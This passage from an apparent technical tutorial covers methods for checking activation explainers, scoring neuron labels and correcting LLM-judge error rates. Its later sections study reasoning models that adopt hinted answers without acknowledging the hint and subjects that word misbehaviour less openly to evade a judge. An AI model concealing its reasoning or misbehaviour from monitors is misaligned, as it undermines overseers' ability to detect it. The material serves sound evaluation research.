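Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to a claim that recurs across neighbouring tokens. They ran their NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim made at the final token had also appeared at the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true of the text. This pattern makes sense for themes, which stay in the activations from one token to the next, while an invented name can change each time. Recurrence is a less useful test for information that the subject holds only briefly. Bazzani and Mossing found secret words far more often at the start of the subject's reply than anywhere else, so a correct report of one might not recur.

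An explainer's habits recur too, so the researcher should also check how often the same claim recurs in unrelated conversations.

Resampling asks the explainer the same question about the same activation several times. The filter in *Building Better Activation Oracles* keeps an answer only if it appears in at least eight of ten samples. This removed most of the oracle's wrong answers, along with many right ones. If an explainer gives a particular answer with probability p each time, independently, the chance that the answer passes the filter is 93% when p is 0.9, about 5% when p is 0.5, and 0.2% when p is 0.3. The filter therefore removes answers that the explainer gives only occasionally, which included most of the wrong answers in this experiment.

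The calculation does not take into account whether the answer is right. The oracle trained on a subject that hides "leaf" gave its top answer an average probability of 0.86 on clues about that word, although the answer was often a different word. A wrong word with that probability would pass the filter about 85% of the time.

The same limit applies when a researcher averages numerical answers, such as an explainer's estimate of how strongly the subject suspects a test. If the estimates are off by b on average and vary around that average with variance σ², the expected squared error of the mean of k independent samples is

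b² + σ²/k

Ten samples reduce the second term to a tenth of its size, and a thousand almost eliminate it. Taking more samples doesn't change the bias b.

Choosing the best of several explanations doesn't get rid of invented claims either. Dingeto generated five explanations for each activation and had a judge with access to the truth pick one. The share of false claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%, because most of the explanations contained the same sort of inventions.

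The agreement filter has therefore been shown to work only for one oracle on one task. Before relying on agreement elsewhere, a researcher should measure how often the agreed answer is right on planted cases that resemble the real one. To expose a steady bias, the researcher has to change something the bias depends on, such as the explainer, the wording of the question or the activation.

Splitting the explainer's work into two steps can also help. When a verbalizer answers a question wrongly, it may not have read the needed information from the activation, or it may have read it and then answered badly. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* has one model rebuild the source text from the activation without seeing the question, and a separate model answer from the rebuilt text. Suppose the source gives the date of an awards ceremony as 9 March 2002 and the final answer is wrong. If the rebuilt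 text has the right date, the answering model made the mistake. If the rebuilt text has the wrong date, the error arose earlier, though the activation may still have held the right date in a form the rebuilding model couldn't recover.

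## Separating bad labels from features with no simple description

A feature's label is harder to check than a claim in an NLA's explanation, because the claim is about one activation and the label has to hold for any text the subject might read. Researchers therefore score a label by how well it predicts when the feature activates. If the score is low, the label may be poor, the model that scored it may have made mistakes, or the feature may have no short description. A researcher who can't tell these apart may mistake an explainer's bad wording for a property of the subject.

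### Simulation scoring

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced simulation scoring. In this last step of the classical pipeline, a simulator (also GPT-4) uses the label to predict how strongly the neuron activates on each token of a text. The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the predictions s:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

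A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activations, and 0 means there is no linear relation. In this invented example, a neuron responds strongly to "puppy" and less strongly to "cat".

| | The | puppy | chased | the | cat | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activations | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | |
| Label "dogs", careful simulator | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
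| Label "pets", careful simulator | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.92 |
| Label "dogs", careless simulator | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |

When the careful simulator uses the label "dogs", the real activations average 3 and the predictions average 2. The squared deviations from these averages add up to 80 in both rows, and the products of the deviations add up to 70, so the score is 70/80, or about 0.88. "Pets" is a better label and scores slightly higher. The careless simulator also marks "chased", perhaps because dogs chase things, which lowers the score for "dogs" to 0.41. Someone who saw only this score might discard a reasonable label or conclude that the neuron is hard to describe.

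The OpenAI researchers also tried a more direct test, which Atkinson and Feucht describe. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and compared the resulting change in the subject's output with the change from using the neuron's average activation instead. This took a lot of compute, so they mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

### Why larger subjects scored lower

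Most of the 307,200 neurons that the researchers labelled scored poorly, and scores fell sharply as the subject model grew. OpenAI suggested that later layers may be harder to explain. Because a score depends on how well the explainer handles a particular neuron, the lower scores don't necessarily mean that larger models have less interpretable neurons, even though only the subject model had changed.

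Suppose one neuron in a large subject model responds to any token that breaks a repeated pattern. GPT-4 might miss this short description and list the tokens instead. Another neuron responds to legal citations, sarcasm and the names of rivers, so no short label covers it. Both neurons get low scores. The fall in scores for larger subject models could therefore come from a growing share of either kind of neuron. A better explainer would restore the scores if the growth is in neurons like the first, but not if it is in neurons that mix unrelated concepts.

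GPT-4 was responsible for some of the low scores, because people wrote better labels than it did and simulated neurons more accurately. To test whether its labels also caused scores to fall as the subject model grew, a researcher could compare the scores of human and GPT-4 labels at each model size. If the gap between them widened with size, GPT-4's labels would be getting worse relative to human ones. If both sets of scores fell equally, the cause could be the neurons or the simulator, since the same simulator would have scored both sets.

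Researchers have also tested units in vision models without using labels. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed people images that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then asked which new images would activate it strongly. People did better with GoogLeNet, a ten-year-old model, than with eight newer ones. The test didn't use a language model to write or score labels, so errors by such a model can't explain the difference. However, the newer models differ from GoogLeNet in more than size, and the result may not apply to language models.

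Another experiment by the OpenAI researchers kept the subject, explainer and simulator the same and changed the feature. In one layer, single neurons averaged a score of 0.147. The researchers then searched for directions in activation space that GPT-4 could explain well, and these averaged 0.718. The explainer and simulator could therefore produce high scores together. But the search adjusted the directions to raise this score, so it favoured concepts that GPT-4 can easily explain. The higher average doesn't show that the original neurons had no short description.

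### High scores for inaccurate labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a sentence. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether that text fit the label.

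On average, neurons activated on only 64% of the cases their labels covered (precision). One neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. The labels covered only 50% of the cases that activated the neurons (recall). The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with neurons at random.

Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as active, while GPT-4 had written its labels from the examples with the strongest activations. Weak activations that the labels never described may therefore explain some of the low recall. They can't explain the low precision, because even the weakest activation counted in a label's favour.

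The original scores missed these errors because of how the researchers had chosen the test excerpts. They scored each label on ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If a fraction p of the corpus contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is

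1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If about one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the label would get a perfect score about 99.5% of the time, although half of what it covers is wrong.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels identified neurons that affect the subject's answers. For example, they copied the values of selected neurons from a run on "The year after 2000 is" into a run on "The year after 2023 is" and checked whether the answer became 2001. In most of these tasks, neurons selected by their GPT-4 labels had about as much effect as randomly selected ones, while neurons selected because their activations tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect. So the subject had neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the labels were a poor way to find them.

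Vague wording makes a bad score even harder to interpret. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contain the phrase "related to". A label like "mentions of pizza and related food items" may or may not include pasta, so two careful scorers could give it different scores. Before blaming either scorer, a researcher can specify what the label includes and excludes, then score it again.

### Detection, fuzzing and output-based scores

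*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) replaced predicting activation strengths with yes-or-no questions, which take less compute to score. In detection scoring, a model is given the label and several excerpts and predicts which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, the model predicts whether marked tokens in the excerpts fit the label. Heap and colleagues used fuzzing in their comparison with random-weight subjects.

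Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 100 excerpts that activate the feature, spread evenly from weak to strong activations, and 100 that don't, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. Across 600 SAE features, the rank correlation with simulation scores was 0.70 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. Disagreement between the two methods can be useful, since a label that names the right word but not the context in which it matters can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

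Neither method reliably reveals a label that is too broad. Suppose a feature responds to "stop" only in the phrase "don't stop", and its label is "the word stop". Random excerpts rarely contain "stop", so the scorer has few chances to make a mistake. EleutherAI, the research group behind the work, similarly criticizes simulation scoring because a model could mark every "stop" and still get a high correlation. A better test would include excerpts that contain "stop" but don't activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues suggest finding them among excerpts that activate similar features.

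Some features are easier to describe by what they do to the subject's output. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. For such features, they developed an output-based score, which they call intervention scoring. The subject writes one text normally and another with the feature artificially strengthened. A scorer then estimates the probability of the label z after reading each text:

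S = E[log p(z | text with the feature strengthened)] − E[log p(z | normal text)]

If the probability of the label "reputation" rises from 2% to 8%, that pair of texts contributes log 4, or about 1.4. Researchers should compare features only at the same strength of intervention, measured by how much it changes the subject's word probabilities. A strong enough intervention can make a subject repeat the same words whatever the prompt, which is easy to label but uninformative. In these tests, SAE features scored higher than random directions, and many features with poor input-based scores had effects the explainer could describe.

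### Whether the metric responds to wrong labels

Even if the scorer makes no mistakes, the formula that turns its answers into a score can give a bad label a perfect score. Suppose a neuron in a vision model activates on pets, and the test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has the same perfect recall as "pet" because it covers all three images that activate the neuron, although it also covers the other three. The label "dog" has the same perfect precision as "pet" because it covers only images that activate the neuron, although it misses the cat. F1 combines precision and recall, and gives 1.0 to "pet", 0.8 to "dog" and 0.67 to "animal".

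Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, turned this idea into two sanity checks and applied them to 18 metrics. They started with the correct concept for a neuron and a list of which inputs contain it. In the missing-labels test, they removed about half of the correct marks at random, as if the concept were too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they added about as many wrong marks as there were correct ones, as if it were too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score after either change. To pass, a metric's score had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, in over 90% of cases on both tests, for real neurons and for simulated ideal ones.

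The table shows some of the results for real neurons. The last column comes from a separate test on neurons with known concepts, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. That test measures how well each metric ranks correct labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0.

| Metric | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Ranking of correct labels |
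|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.80 |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |

Only five metrics passed: correlation over all inputs, the area under the precision-recall curve, F1, cosine similarity, and intersection over union (the number of inputs that both contain the concept and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either). Correlation failed when half the inputs were those that activated the neuron most strongly, as in the OpenAI researchers' scoring. This failure fits Huang and colleagues' finding that labels with high scores were often inaccurate.

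Most failures occurred because the concepts were rare. Suppose a feature activates on 10 of 10,000 inputs, and a label covers those 10 and 10 others. The 10 extra inputs are half of what the label covers but only 0.1% of the 9,990 inactive inputs, so precision falls from 1 to 0.5 while AUROC falls only from 1 to 0.9995.

Current practice has the same problem, because detection accuracy on equal numbers of activating and random non-activating excerpts estimates balanced accuracy, which failed the extra-labels test. A researcher can still use detection accuracy to find labels that miss much of what activates a feature, but needs harder negative examples to find labels that are too broad.

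Some methods test a label by generating text or images that fit it and checking whether they activate the feature. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that these methods favour labels that are too narrow, because they never examine inputs that activate the feature but don't fit the label.

Passing both checks is a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passed, for example, but is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

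### Human ratings beyond the strongest activations

People can score labels in place of a model, but human studies usually show them only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, which measures only recall. Estimating the correlation over all inputs is much more expensive. Rating 50,000 images for one neuron and one label would cost about $600.

*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) chose images more carefully, which reduced the number needed to estimate the correlation by a factor of about 13. Most concepts are rare, so a small random sample may contain no examples. The paper used the neuron's activations and an image model's guesses about which images contain the concept to select images likely to affect the correlation. It then corrected for this selection by multiplying each image's contribution by p(x)/q(x), where p is the image's probability of selection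 in a uniform sample and q is its actual probability. An image ten times as likely to be selected as in a uniform sample therefore counts a tenth as much.

The human raters also made mistakes, at an estimated rate of 23%. For a rare concept, wrong marks can outnumber correct ones. If 10 of 1,000 images contain the concept, one rater would correctly mark about 8 of them and wrongly mark about 228 others, so a good label would get a low score because of the raters' errors.

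To deal with this, the researchers combined several ratings using Bayes' rule. Suppose the concept has a prior probability of 5% and each rater errs independently 23% of the time. If all three raters mark an image, the probability that it contains the concept is

(0.05 × 0.77³) / (0.05 × 0.77³ + 0.95 × 0.23³) ≈ 0.66

If only two of the three mark it, the probability is about 0.15. A majority vote would treat the concept as present in both cases. The calculation depends on the assumed error rate, which can vary by concept. An earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), estimated this rate at 13% from five neurons with clear concepts such as lizards.

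The main study compared five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two vision models, with 180 images per neuron and three raters per image. The best method's labels had an average correlation of about 0.2. It was the only method designed to describe the whole range of activations. Newer methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones. Because scores were low across all five methods and came from human raters, a single bad explainer or scoring model is a less likely cause. But the other four methods all concentrate on strong activations, so they could share a weakness.

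### Replacing one part at a time

To find the cause of a low score, a researcher can keep the feature fixed and change the other parts of the analysis one by one. The excerpts used for scoring should differ from those used to write the label.

1. **Replace the explainer.** Give the same examples to a stronger model and to a person, and score the new labels with the same scorer and excerpts. If one of them scores much higher, the feature has a short description and the original label was poor. If none does, the explainers may share a limitation. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B had almost the same median detection scores (0.75 and 0.74), and human labels scored about as well.

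2. **Replace the scorer.** Keep the label and have a stronger model or a person judge the same excerpts. When Paulo and colleagues replaced their 70-billion-parameter scorer with an 8-billion-parameter one, the median fuzzing score fell from 0.76 to 0.69. Random labels scored 0.51, so the weaker scorer lost more than a quarter of the labels' lead over random ones.

3. **Replace the examples.** First change the examples that the explainer sees, then separately change the excerpts used for scoring. One feature had a detection score of 0.54 when the explainer saw randomly chosen activating examples and wrote a vague label about prepositions and possession. When it saw only the strongest examples, it wrote a label about food and leftovers that scored 0.89. For another feature, the strongest examples led to a label about buffers, which scored 0.74. A random selection also included "Buffy" and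 Civil War "buffs", and the broader label scored 0.93. Neither way of choosing examples is always better. The researcher should also try longer excerpts, because 32 tokens may leave out the context to which a feature responds.

4. **Insert a known feature.** Write a program that activates on a known kind of text, such as four-digit years, and treat its outputs as a feature's activations. Score the correct label first. Its score is the ceiling for this scorer and these excerpts. Then have the explainer write its own label from examples. If the correct label scores 0.95 and the explainer's label scores 0.65, the explainer has failed on a feature that definitely has a short description.

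The same score can be good or poor depending on the ceiling, which is the score of a correct label for a similar known feature. Suppose random labels score 0.51 and an unknown feature's label scores 0.77. If the ceiling is 0.80, the unknown feature's label gets 90% of the possible improvement over a random label (0.26 out of 0.29). If the ceiling is 0.98, it gets only 55% (0.26 out of 0.47).

The known feature should resemble the unknown one in how often it activates and how much context it needs. A single-word feature would set too high a standard for one that responds to sarcasm. Atkinson and Feucht describe a test with more varied known features, which are functions that respond to text fitting a description such as "contains sarcasm". An explanation method called SASC identified 88% of them, and about 67% when the researchers added noise or restricted the texts it could use. Its examples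 came from the same dataset as the descriptions, which may have made the task easier.

Small differences in accuracy for a single feature may be noise, since the standard error is about 0.03 with 200 excerpts and an accuracy of 0.75. Changing one part at a time can also miss a problem that involves two parts. For example, a more precise label may score no better until it is used with a stronger scorer. If none of the individual changes helps, the researcher should also try the best explainer, scorer and examples together.

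If the score remains low while similar known features score well, the researcher can allow a longer label. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* tests this automatically on one of the vision models. Labels with a single concept had an average correlation of 0.18. When the same method could combine concepts with different weights, as in "3 × dog + 2 × cat", it used about four concepts per neuron and the average rose to 0.29. An improvement like this suggests that a feature mixes several concepts, each with a simple description.

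If longer labels don't help either, the feature may still represent a single concept. OpenAI notes that some neurons could represent concepts that people don't understand or have no words for, in which case a human explainer would fail too. The researcher should also try an output-based label before concluding that a feature has no simple description, because all of these input-based tests could miss a simple description of a feature like the one for reputation.

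## Correcting for a judge's error rates

A label's score depends on the scorer as well as on the label. The same problem arises when a judge grades a subject's outputs, for instance by deciding whether the reasoning behind each answer admits to using a hint. If the judge makes mistakes, the share of outputs it flags will usually differ from the true share. A researcher can correct for this by having people grade some of the same outputs to estimate the judge's error rates, but the rates for one subject may not apply to another.

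### Sensitivity, specificity and the corrected rate

Sensitivity is how often the judge flags an output that shows the behaviour in question. Specificity is how often it doesn't flag an output that lacks the behaviour. Researchers often report only the judge's rate of agreement with human graders, which combines the two. If a subject shows the behaviour in 10% of its outputs, a judge that never flags anything is right 90% of the time, with a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.

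Let θ be the true rate of the behaviour and p the share of outputs that the judge flags. Some flags fall on outputs with the behaviour and some on outputs without it, so

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. The researcher estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of outputs that both people and the judge have graded.

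The uncorrected rate is too high for rare behaviours and too low for common ones. For example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95 overstates the rate of any behaviour whose true rate is below one in three, and understates the rate of anything more common. When a behaviour is rare, false alarms on the many clean outputs outnumber the misses. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a specificity of only 0.7. At most true rates, the usual 95% interval around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate, while the interval around the corrected rate contained it about 95% of the time.

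### Two subjects with the same true rate

Suppose subjects A and B both misbehave 10% of the time. The judge's specificity is 0.95 on both, but its sensitivity is 0.9 on A and 0.6 on B, perhaps because B words its misbehaviour less openly.

| | Subject A | Subject B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 10% |
| Correct flags | 9% | 6% |
| False alarms | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Observed rate | 13.5% | 10.5% |
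| Corrected with A's error rates | 10% | 6.5% |
| Corrected with the subject's own error rates | 10% | 10% |

B looks better behaved than A by three percentage points, but the whole difference comes from the judge's errors. Correcting both subjects with the judge's error rates on A widens the gap to 3.5 points, because the formula divides the false difference by 0.85. B's figure returns to 10% only when it is corrected with the judge's error rates on B.

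Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the error that comes from borrowing another subject's rates:

error = [θ × Δsensitivity − (1 − θ) × Δspecificity] / (borrowed sensitivity + borrowed specificity − 1)

Each Δ is the subject's own value minus the borrowed one. For B, this gives 0.1 × (−0.3) / 0.85, or −3.5 points. Specificity matters much more than sensitivity when the behaviour is rare. At a true rate of 10%, a difference of 0.03 in specificity causes about as much error as a difference of 0.3 in sensitivity.

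Fiedler also found this problem in real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judge, Mistral Large, read their reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option. Its sensitivity to correct reasoning was 0.988 on Qwen but 0.746 on Gemma.

| Estimate of accuracy | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference |
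|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Judge, uncorrected | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 |

(The estimates are medians over resampled data, so the differences don't match exactly.) Gemma was the better model, but the judge ranked it well behind Qwen, and correcting with Qwen's error rates more than doubled the error. The 95% interval for that correction ran from −49 to −19 points, so the wrong result would have looked conclusive.

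A researcher therefore has to validate the judge separately on each subject model. Finding no clear difference between the error rates isn't enough to justify pooling them. On MMLU-Pro's maths questions, the difference in the judge's overall quality between the two models was compatible with zero, but correcting with Qwen's rates still gave an estimated gap of −8.9 points when the true gap was +0.3.

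### When the judge is near chance

Using each model's own error rates removed the false ranking in biology, but the interval for Gemma's accuracy then ran from 0% to 100%. The interval was this wide because of the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge. When J is 0, the judge flags outputs with and without the behaviour equally often, so the observed rate contains no information about the true rate and the formula divides by zero.

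The formula greatly magnifies small errors when the judge is barely better than chance. With a sensitivity of 0.55 and a specificity of 0.5, J is 0.05, so a one-point error in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by 20 points. Mistral Large's J on Gemma's biology answers was 0.094.

The corrected rate can also fall below 0% or above 100%. If a judge with a specificity of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.9 flags only 4% of outputs, the formula gives −1.2%. A slightly negative result may be sampling noise, but a strongly negative one suggests that the error rates don't apply to this subject. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each subject, with intervals, and making a weaker claim when J is low.

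### Different judges on the same reasoning

Changing the judge can alter a result as much as changing the subject. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 questions with hints towards wrong answers. Young kept the 10,276 reasoning traces in which a model had switched to the hinted answer, and measured how many acknowledged the hint in three ways:

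- 38 text patterns, such as a reference to what the professor suggested, found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of traces;
- a pipeline that used the same patterns, then sent unmatched traces to a panel of three models, found one in 82.6%;
- Claude Sonnet 4 found one in 69.7%.

The first figure is less certain than the other two because Young's breakdown by hint type implies about 82% for the patterns alone. The pipeline and Sonnet differed by up to 30.6 points on a single model and ranked the models differently.

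| Model | Pipeline | Rank | Claude Sonnet 4 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 1 | 68.3% | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 2 | 89.9% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 4 | 74.8% | 5 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 71.9% | 9 | 81.0% | 3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 12 | 39.7% | 12 |

Across all 12 models, the rank correlation was 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.90. A reader who saw only the pipeline's results would have called Qwen3.5-27B the most open of the 12 about using hints.

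The disagreement was greatest for sycophancy hints, where the prompt attributes an answer to someone such as a professor. The pipeline found acknowledgements in 97.3% of these traces and Sonnet in 53.9%. In 883 traces only the pipeline found one, and in two only Sonnet did. Typically, the model mentioned the professor's suggestion, worked through the problem, and said it had reached the same answer. The patterns detect any mention of the hint, whereas Sonnet tended to require that the model give it as a reason. Similar rates can also hide disagreement. For what Young calls grader hints, the verdicts differed on 19% of traces, but the two rates were only 2.9 points apart because the differences mostly cancelled out.

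Some of the gap may have other causes. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), the companion study, Sonnet and the panel received the same instructions, but Sonnet saw up to 8,000 characters of each trace and the panel only 4,000.

Young had no human labels, so nobody can calculate either judge's sensitivity or specificity from this experiment, or determine which ranking is right. Young suggests reporting the range from 69.7% to 82.6%, which warns readers that the result depends on the judge. The true rate could still lie outside that range if the judges share an error. *Lie to Me* attributes the lack of labels to the cost of grading thousands of traces by hand, but the correction needs human labels for only a sample of them.

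### How many outputs people need to grade

A judge's error rates can remain uncertain even when it agrees closely with a small set of human labels. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a judge decided whether a model's reasoning acknowledged a source of bias, and it matched the researchers' labels on 49 of 50 traces. But those traces covered two models and three types of bias, so each combination had only eight or nine. Even if the judge got all eight right for one combination, its error rate there could be as high as 31% (at 95% confidence). Estimates of its sensitivity use even fewer traces, because only those with an acknowledgement count.

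If people grade m₁ outputs with the behaviour and m₀ without it, and the judge grades a very large number of others, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[θ² × sens × (1 − sens) / m₁ + (1 − θ)² × spec × (1 − spec) / m₀] / J²

For subject A, 100 labels of each kind give a 95% interval of about 10% ± 4.6 points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from specificity, so using more of the 200 labels on clean outputs narrows the interval. With 173 clean outputs and 27 with misbehaviour, it is ± 3.7 points.

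People could instead grade 200 random outputs from A and ignore the judge, which would give ± 4.2 points. Using the judge therefore reduces the number of labels needed by about a fifth at best, and only if the 27 examples of misbehaviour are already available. Finding them at a rate of 10% would mean grading about 270 outputs. For subject B, where J is 0.55, the correction takes more than twice as many labels as grading outputs directly.

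*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with recent models. Eight models judged one another's answers, in 56 pairs of judge and subject. Using the judge could reduce the number of human labels needed in only six pairs on MMLU-Pro, and in none on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images. These counts leave out the work of finding suitable examples. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as direct grading. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right almost as often as Sonnet.

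Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges saved labels on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, they found that using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge did save labels. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 0.85 on both to save any labels, even at a true rate of 50%, where savings are easiest.

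### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method that doesn't require sensitivity or specificity. For a judge, it works as follows:

1. The judge grades a large set of the subject's outputs.
2. People grade a smaller random sample of outputs from the same subject.
3. The judge grades that sample too, and the researcher subtracts its rate from the human rate.
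4. The researcher adds this difference to the judge's rate on the large set.

Suppose subject A misbehaves in 10% of its outputs, and the judge flags 13.5% of a set of 10,000. People grade another 400 and find misbehaviour in 46 (11.5%), while the judge flags 59 of the same 400 (14.75%). The judge overcounts by 3.25 points on these 400, so the corrected estimate is 13.5 − 3.25, or 10.25%. This is closer to the true 10% than the 11.5% from human grading alone. By chance, misbehaviour was more common in the 400 than in subject A's outputs overall, and the judge's flag rate was also higher on the 400 than on the 10,000, which made the sampling error visible.

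A refined version gives the judge a weight λ:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the sample)

With λ = 1, the weighted method is the procedure above, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is right on average for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased. The best λ approaches zero as the judge approaches chance, so a useless judge does little harm. On Fiedler's biology questions, only the weighted method put Gemma ahead. But it estimated the lead at 14.2 points, and its interval (9.0 to 19.5) excluded the true lead of 4.8.

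The human sample also has to come from the same kind of outputs as the large set. Suppose a researcher finds that the judge overcounts by an average of 3.5 percentage points on subject A, then moves to prompts where A misbehaves 30% of the time. The judge now flags 30.5%, and subtracting 3.5 gives 27%. The sensitivity and specificity formula still gives 30%, provided the judge's error rates haven't changed. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason. But if people can grade a fresh random sample for every subject and set of prompts, prediction-powered inference is usually the safer choice.

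### How much a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on what any such method can gain. Let ρ be the correlation between the human grades and the judge's grades. However many outputs the judge grades, it can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

This factor is about 2.3 for subject A, so 400 human labels are worth about 900. It is 1.4 for subject B, so the same 400 are worth about 560.

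Dorner and colleagues then considered a judge that grades correctly no more often than the subject answers correctly. For such a judge, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the judge can at most double the effective number of human labels. Suppose a subject gets 90 of 100 questions right, and the judge rejects all ten wrong answers but also ten right ones. The judge makes as many mistakes as the subject, and half of its rejections are wrong, but it still multiplies the effective number of human labels by 1.8. The proof of the twofold limit covers every unbiased method that combines human labels on a random sample with a judge's yes-or-no grades.

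In their experiments, the factor was often well below two. On MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, it exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no grades raised the factor somewhat, but it stayed below two when the subject was stronger than the judge.

The limit also matters for rare misbehaviour. If subject A misbehaved in only 2% of its outputs, it would behave properly in 98% of them, while the same judge would be right about 95% of the time. The savings factor would then fall from 2.3 to 1.3. Savings can be larger when checking an output is much easier than producing it, or when the subject is much weaker than the judge.

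### When the human labels are uncertain

All these methods treat the human grades as correct. If people wrongly mark 2% of clean outputs as misbehaviour, they will measure a true rate of 10% as 11.8%, and even a perfectly executed correction will converge on 11.8%.

Having two people grade the same outputs as a judge gives some idea of how often the judge errs. In *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), two physicians regraded 234 medical answers from Google's Gemma-3. They agreed with each other on 93.6% of answers and with the judge on about 82%. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.78 between the physicians but only 0.36 and 0.26 between each physician and the judge. The paper attributes the low values to the rarity of positive cases rather than to real disagreement. That explanation is doubtful, because the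 physicians reached 0.78 on the same answers, and the judge disagreed with each of them almost three times as often as they disagreed with each other.

How good a judge looks also depends on the human baseline. Researchers often compare the judge with a single label pooled from several people's grades, which is a different test from comparing one person with another. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that such comparisons often made judges look as good as people or better, but that people did better overall on all three benchmarks when the human baseline was matched.

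Sometimes an item has no single right grade to recover. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) note that careful raters can disagree because the instructions allow more than one reading. Forcing each rater to choose one option hides this ambiguity, so they suggest letting raters mark every option they consider reasonable. When they compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the judge selected by standard validation performed 34% worse than the one selected after allowing for several reasonable answers. They also warn that ambiguous labels undermine prediction-powered inference.

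Young's traces are ambiguous in this way because a model can mention a professor's suggestion without giving it as a reason. A researcher could ask raters separately whether a trace mentions the suggestion and whether it gives the suggestion as a reason, then measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on each question. A judge might be accurate about mentions but poor at recognising reasons, and a single question about whether the model "acknowledged" the hint would hide that difference.

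## Measuring the errors that models share

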